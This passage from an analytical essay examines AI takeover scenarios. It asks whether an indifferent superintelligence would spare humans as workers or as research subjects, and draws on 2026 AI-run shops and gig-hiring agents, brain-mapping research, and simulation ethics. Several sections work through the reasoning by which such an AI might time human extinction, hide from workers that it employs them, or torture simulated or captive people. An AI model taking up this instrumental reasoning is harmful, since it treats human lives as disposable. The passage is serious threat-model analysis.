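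Cotra's forecast leaves AI little time to take over physical work. If AI overtakes the best human experts at computer tasks in 2032, it has about four years left to become self-sufficient within the ten years she forecasts. Ten million robots would become 160 million in that time if their number doubled every year. That is more than the tens of millions of workers Lee thinks an AI-run society would need, but her forecast could still fail if the robots were not good enough. If they could not repair each other, or could not handle the last 1 percent of jobs in mines and chip factories, the AI would still need people.

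### AI agents that hire people

Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold increase depends on AI managing human labour very well. *The Industrial Explosion* breaks the increase down into individual workers producing twice as much, organisations running three times as well, and twice as many people doing manual work. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, have already begun to employ people, but with much weaker results.

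In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The company said Luna hired staff because it "knew that she needed them" (blooloop, *Andon Market*). Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. By June it had two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026). Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, while the workers greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

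The shop run by the AI Luna can't open without human employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, which left the shop with no staff on some days and forced it to close. Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules.

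Luna has not made a profit either. After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about as much on AI alone, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Etailment reports that just over $60,000 was left, but a month earlier Entrepreneur had already reported a $62,000 loss.

Andon Labs also has an agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Mona missed the deadline for ordering bread several times, so the staff bought pastries at a supermarket. One worker said Mona would have found it very hard to cope without him there to fix things. The café spent about $38,000 and took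 in $9,000 in its first months. Andon Labs then switched to a different AI model, which ordered less.

Some of this dependence comes from laws and institutions, and would end if an AI took control. For example, Mona couldn't sign up for the identification app that most business in Sweden requires, and Luna needed help with permits. An AI in control would still need someone to do physical work, such as unloading deliveries.

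Other agents hire people for single jobs through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists taking a photograph, attending a meeting and tasting food among the jobs on offer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. At least 99 came through channels meant for software, although a person could have been behind some of those. The median pay was $25. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker as hired.

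A reporter who tried the site for two days earned nothing, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests. According to Wilkins's *Boss Moves*, the reporter's last job was to put up Valentine's Day flyers, which turned out to be part of an advertising campaign for AI.

These cases show how poorly agents managed people in 2026. They are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably not make mistakes like overlooking a café's lack of a stove. But they also show that people can be useful to an AI and still be easy to replace. RentAHuman had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to Mehta and Deshkumar, and the 303 jobs drew almost 51,000 applications. An agent that needs a photograph has no reason to care which of those people takes it, or what happens to the others.

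### What dependence protects

Cotra writes that AIs would seem to need self-sufficiency before they could drive humanity extinct. An AI that planned ahead would have a very strong reason to wait. By the earlier estimate, each year of delay loses about 2 parts in 10 billion of the reachable universe, so even a delay of 50 years, Lee's median, would lose only about one part in 100 million. If killing people too early carried a 1 percent risk that the AI's industry would collapse for good, the expected loss would be about a million times larger. Only an AI that was very impatient, or that saw people as a serious danger, would have reason to hurry.

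But the same AI would have a strong reason to build replacements for human workers, and it might manage without people before it was self-sufficient. Suppose it has enough spare chips and parts to run for five years, and expects robots to take over the remaining human jobs in three. It no longer needs the people who do those jobs, even though no robot can do them yet. It could also shrink its industry for a while and run fewer copies of itself.

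The AI would not need everyone even before that point. Suppose it depends on 50 million workers, and each of them depends on three other people, such as farmers, doctors and children. That is 200 million people, or 2.5 percent of everyone now alive. But an early AI might not know who they are. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that AI uses from the rest of the economy. A chip factory may rely on a valve from a small firm, which relies on a mechanic whom no database connects to chips. While the AI was unsure whom it needed, it would be safer to leave nearly everyone alone. It might even want more people in manual jobs, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. As it learned more about its supply chain, it could protect fewer people.

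All this assumes that the AI understands how much it depends on people. Luna and Mona both had human staff, but still made plans that ignored what the staff could do or whether any would be there. An AI could know that it needed miners and technicians, but overlook one job that its robots couldn't do. That mistake could lead it to kill everyone, even though its own machines would eventually fail without human labour.

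Workers might also be able to shut down an AI that depended on them, if enough of those in mines, power stations and chip factories stopped work. Lee hopes that people would refuse to wear cameras and earpieces and obey an AI. But they would have to know that they were working for one, and they might not. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 listings on RentAHuman described the poster as human, including all 99 posted through software channels. An AI could also offer good pay or medical treatment, and many people might accept, especially if each did only a small and harmless-looking part of the work.

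### Workers an AI no longer needs

Turchin thinks killing former workers might take more effort than their atoms are worth, especially if the AI would rather work in space and doesn't want the Earth's materials.

The comparison with atoms leaves out the land. A human body contains roughly 200 kWh of chemical energy. By the earlier estimate, an AI could get 80 kWh a day by covering one person's farmland with solar collectors, so the land would yield more than the body within three days. If removing a person took 1,000 kWh, the AI could not recover that energy from the body, but it could recover it from the land in 13 days.

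An indifferent AI also wouldn't have to kill people deliberately if its industrial growth killed them anyway, as Greenblatt expects. Former workers might be in particular danger if they relied on the AI for power, food and medicine, because it could save resources by ending those deliveries.

Turchin's suggestion is more plausible for an AI that had moved its industry into space before it stopped needing workers. It might then have no immediate use for the Earth's surface, and people who could grow their own food might live there undisturbed. But they would be safe only until the AI found a use for the planet that made it worth coming back.

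## Whether simulations would require living humans

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still want to simulate people, for example to estimate what kinds of AI other civilisations build. That would be a reason to keep people alive only if they improved the simulations more than stored data could. Turchin expects stored data to provide much of what an AI would need. He writes that an AI could keep information about human history and DNA for billions of years, and bring people back if it later found a use for them.

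### What an AI could keep

The table lists six things a simulator might want. The data weights are based on the diamond storage that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. They are calculated from assumed sizes of 1 megabyte for each of 130 million books, 1.5 gigabytes per genome, 1 gigabyte per hour of video and 100 terabytes per brain.

| What the AI keeps | What it adds to a model of how civilisations develop | Weight |
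|---|---|---|
| The text of every book | Events, laws, inventions and ideas that someone wrote down | 20 nanograms |
| Everyone's genome | Ancestry, migrations and inherited differences | 2 milligrams |
| Video of everyone's whole life | How people behave in situations that arise | 1 kilogram |
| Scans of all brains | Memories and skills that nobody recorded, and possibly people to simulate | 130 grams |
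| 500 living people | Answers to new questions, and a check on the models | 5,000 tonnes |
| Everyone, in space habitats | How a large society changes | 80 billion tonnes |

Keeping 500 people alive would take about 5 million times as much material as the heaviest set of data.

Living people would also tell the AI little about most of history. Of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, more than 90 billion are dead, and sparing the rest would not recover what the dead knew. But an AI that wanted to learn how civilisations build superintelligences would care most about the period when humans built one, and its builders would probably still be alive. Their memories might explain undocumented decisions, so the AI would have good reason to interview or scan them. It would have much less reason to keep people with no connection to them.

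### How well models predict people

Language models can already imitate particular people to some extent. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered surveys as the person interviewed. The participants answered the same surveys twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always answer the same way twice.

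On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the models given interviews matched people's answers about 69 percent of the time. When asked again, people matched their own answers about 81 percent of the time, so the models did 85 percent as well as the people themselves. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views did 71 percent as well, so the interviews closed about half of the gap between those models and the people.

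A later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker results. The researchers built models of people from their answers to about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their models. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. Such models would make everyone in a simulation of history too ordinary, which would matter if unusual people sometimes change its course.

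Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to model human behaviour in general instead of particular people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they describe Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

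Critics doubt that Centaur makes these choices the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall lists of up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to pick a particular answer. Centaur often still chose the answer that would have been right in the original experiment, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data without understanding the task.

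A superintelligence could presumably learn far more from the same interviews and experiments. The failures still matter, because an AI simulating other histories would have to predict people in situations that no data covers. Liu and Ding had to invent new tests to find out whether Centaur had learned how people choose or only what they usually chose, because its training data could not show this. If no people were alive, an AI could still invent such tests, but it would have nobody to compare the results with.

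### Mapping and emulating brains

A brain emulation might get around this problem, because it would copy the process that produces behaviour. Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many.

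A brain map can be useful even without much other information. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly map into a simple simulation and activated the neurons that detect sugar. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond and that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But it left out hormones and learning, so it does not emulate a fly's whole mental life.

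Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. A scan that recorded only connections might therefore not be enough to simulate a person, in which case Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 100 terabytes per brain would be too low.

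Researchers have mapped only small pieces of larger brains. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before mapping it, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. An AI could combine activity recordings with a structural map in the same way for humans, but the subjects would have to be alive for the recordings.

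*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) describes a similar piece of human brain. Imaging it took one microscope 326 days and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so imaging one would take the same microscope about a million years. Storage would be a smaller problem. Even the raw images of all 8 billion brains, stored in Armstrong and Sandberg's diamond, would weigh about 2,200 tonnes, less than half as much as a habitat for 500 people.

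### What living people could add

The best argument for keeping people alive is that records omit much of what they know and how they would act in new situations, and an AI that killed them before scanning them could never recover that detail. Scanning everyone would take an early AI a lot of resources. Turchin wrote in 2024 that an AI may therefore have to preserve people until scanning takes fewer resources, by which time it would have less use for their atoms.

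This is a good argument for waiting, but the people wouldn't have to stay alive. An AI could preserve their brains and scan them later. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to a team that had preserved a pig's brain with its connections intact. The team used chemicals to fix the brain in place and then cooled it to −135 °C. Eight billion human brains would weigh about 11 million tonnes, some 7,000 times less than habitats for the people would weigh.

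This resembles Turchin's fallback of killing people "in a reversible way". He expects matter and computation to become easier for the AI to obtain, so it could postpone reconstructing anyone.

However, nobody has shown that such a death is reversible. Preservation might keep the connections and lose something else a simulation needs. An early AI might also find it hard to preserve everyone at once. If a robot took an hour to preserve a brain, a million robots would need about 11 months for all 8 billion people, and factories built only 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If the AI preserved only a sample of people, it would lose the unique information in everyone else.

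People brought back later might also be harder to work with. *Epistle to the Successor* warns the AI that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust it. Their trust would matter if the AI wanted to study how they cooperate, negotiate or build new machines. It would matter less if the AI could remove their memory of what had happened, or run them in a simulation where it had never happened.

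A reader of Turchin's 2017 letter made a different case for living minds. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a physicist works out the laws of another universe and sees no need to visit it. The reader objected that however much physics she knew, she could not know what the living things there would think, what art they would make or what would make them weep. People keep creating things that earlier records don't contain, so an AI that killed them would lose all their future ideas as well as the details of their past.

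An archive cannot produce new human ideas, which is an argument for letting a society continue. But an AI would want new ideas only if they helped with its goal. To learn how other civilisations build AI, it would need to know how people develop without an AI in charge, and it could not learn that from a society under its control. The AI's presence might change people more than anything else did. A simulation that hid the AI could avoid this problem if it were accurate enough.

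### How many people an AI would keep for research

Living people would be most useful for testing whether the AI's models of them were right, and this would take few people. If an AI wanted to know how often people make a certain choice, studying 1,000 randomly chosen people would give an answer to within about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about 1. Studying all 8 billion would reduce the error to about 0.001 percentage points. That extra precision seems of little use, since the differences between humans and aliens would be far larger.

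The AI could also choose its subjects for variety. A random sample would need 100 million people to include about 100 with a trait that occurs in one person in a million. An AI with access to medical records or genomes could pick those 100.

Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, told Turchin that the intellectual value of humans would justify only "a handful of humans as lab rats". The number depends on what the AI studies. Research on basic questions about memory or vision might require a few dozen people, while sustaining a population for many generations might require a few thousand.

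The hostile reply to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* adds one use for living humans that data might not serve. If the AI were not conscious but needed a conscious being for some task, it could force a small captive population to do it. To study dreams, hallucinations or the effects of psychedelic drugs, it might need only a collection of living brains. The AI could keep humans for these uses and still kill almost everyone, and the survivors would have little that most people value.

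Research on whole societies would need more people. The AI could not learn how stock markets crash or empires fall from 500 people in a habitat. If it kept 1,000 separate settlements of 10,000 people, each with different laws and resources, it would need 10 million people, or about 0.1 percent of everyone now alive. At Turchin's 10 tonnes each, they would need 100 million tonnes of material.

The settlements would give results slowly, because each would have to develop in real time, and people took about 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first computers. By the estimates given earlier, a mature AI could simulate all of human history in a fraction of a second. It might keep some settlements to check that its simulations were accurate, but it could end the experiment once the simulations matched the settlements well enough.

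### More detail about a single civilisation

Even perfect knowledge of humans would leave the AI with only one civilisation to generalise from. Suppose it wants to know what share of their resources alien AIs spend on weapons, on average. Call the typical difference between one civilisation and the average *b*, the typical error in measuring one civilisation *m*, and the number of civilisations it has studied *k*. If each is a random draw and the errors are independent, the typical error in its estimate of the average is

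√((b² + m²) / k)

Suppose *b* is 20 percentage points and *m* is 10. With humans as its only example, the AI's typical error is about 22 points. If it learned everything about humans, *m* would fall to zero, but its error would fall only to 20. If it instead measured four civilisations, each half as accurately, with *m* at 20, its error would be about 14 points.

The AI would not know *b* either, because one example contains no information about how much examples differ, so it might badly misjudge how uncertain it was. Simulating humans with variations would produce a range of outcomes, but the range would depend partly on which variations the AI thought to try.

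Some developments in human history happened independently more than once. People invented farming separately in several parts of the world, and the civilisations of the Americas developed writing and cities without contact with Europe or Asia. An AI could compare these histories to learn which steps usually happen and which depend on luck. But all these people belonged to one species, so their societies probably differed less from each other than humans would from aliens. Most of the evidence is in the ground, in books and in genomes, and would survive without living people.

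An AI that wanted more variety would do better to study other animals than to add another billion humans to its sample. Chimpanzees, crows and octopuses evolved in very different ways, and their genomes would weigh less than a milligram. None of them has built a civilisation, so they could help the AI estimate how minds vary but not which minds build superintelligences.

### What surviving as a simulation would be worth

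An AI that needed accurate models of people might run simulated humans for millions of years after the last living human had died. Whether this would count as survival depends on what makes someone the same person over time. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 54 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and about 28 percent thought the person would survive. If the AI stored a scan of a person but never ran it, the person would not have a digital life either.

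The simulated people would also not have to be copies of anyone now alive. An AI simulating ancient Rome or alternative histories might create billions of people without including any of those who had hoped to survive. Turchin's argument that each person holds unique information would help here only if the AI used that person's information in the simulation.

Nobody knows whether simulated people would be conscious. Bostrom (2003) assumes that they would be if the computer ran the right program, because consciousness depends on how a mind works and not on what it is made of. If he is right, the AI's research subjects would include people who could enjoy their lives or suffer, whereas if he is wrong, the simulation would contain no one who could do either.

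In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". An AI might create vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, expose them to different conditions, and destroy them once it had the information it needed. People outside the computer might not notice. An AI could also cause this harm by accident, because predicting someone very accurately might involve creating a conscious copy of that person.

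An accurate simulation of human history would contain a great deal of suffering. For most of the past, about half of all children died before they grew up. If a complete simulation included 100 billion conscious people, tens of billions would die young, and the AI might run it thousands of times. Simulations of evolution could add far more suffering. The 10,000 runs considered earlier would each contain 500 million years of animal life, for a total of 5 trillion years, although it is uncertain how many of the animals could suffer.

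The AI could avoid much of the suffering in its simulations by running simplified histories, in which most people are characters with no inner life. It would do so if this saved computing power, but it would have no reason to leave out pain that made its results more accurate.

For this reason, some people worry that letters like Turchin's may lead to something worse than extinction. An AI persuaded that humans are useful for research would have a reason to keep them but not to make their lives worth living. Turchin answers that a simulated life could be good. This is true of accurate simulations as well as pleasant ones. If an AI copied an ordinary happy life in every relevant detail, the copy should be about as happy as the original, at least while the simulation ran.

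But the AI would choose which lives to simulate based on what it could learn from them. To find out why civilisations collapse, it would simulate famines and wars more often than quiet decades. Turchin also asks the AI to let people live as they wish, though its research would not require this.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that people who factory-farm animals don't usually want them to suffer. The suffering is a side effect of getting something useful out of them. The post argues that a mature superintelligence would have no such use for humanity, and so no instrumental reason to put people in similar conditions. If so, the many substitutes that make humans easy to discard would also protect them from this kind of exploitation.

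The Reddit user who compared humans to working dogs also imagined something close to factory farming, in which AIs raised humans for brain tissue or other parts that were hard to make artificially. The user thought breeding whole humans for this would probably soon become unnecessary. The user considered information a more likely reason for an AI to keep people like livestock, and people might take longer to replace as a source of it.

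A reader of Turchin's 2017 letter asked whether a hostile AI could copy his plan and simulate friendly AIs, so that a real friendly AI would not know whether it was in a simulation. Turchin replied that this would take enormous resources, and that the hostile AI would have to preserve humans to make its simulations work. He conceded that such a contest might lead the hostile AI to torture humans to bargain with a friendly AI that cared about them. He hoped that all sides would find that being benevolent took fewer resources.
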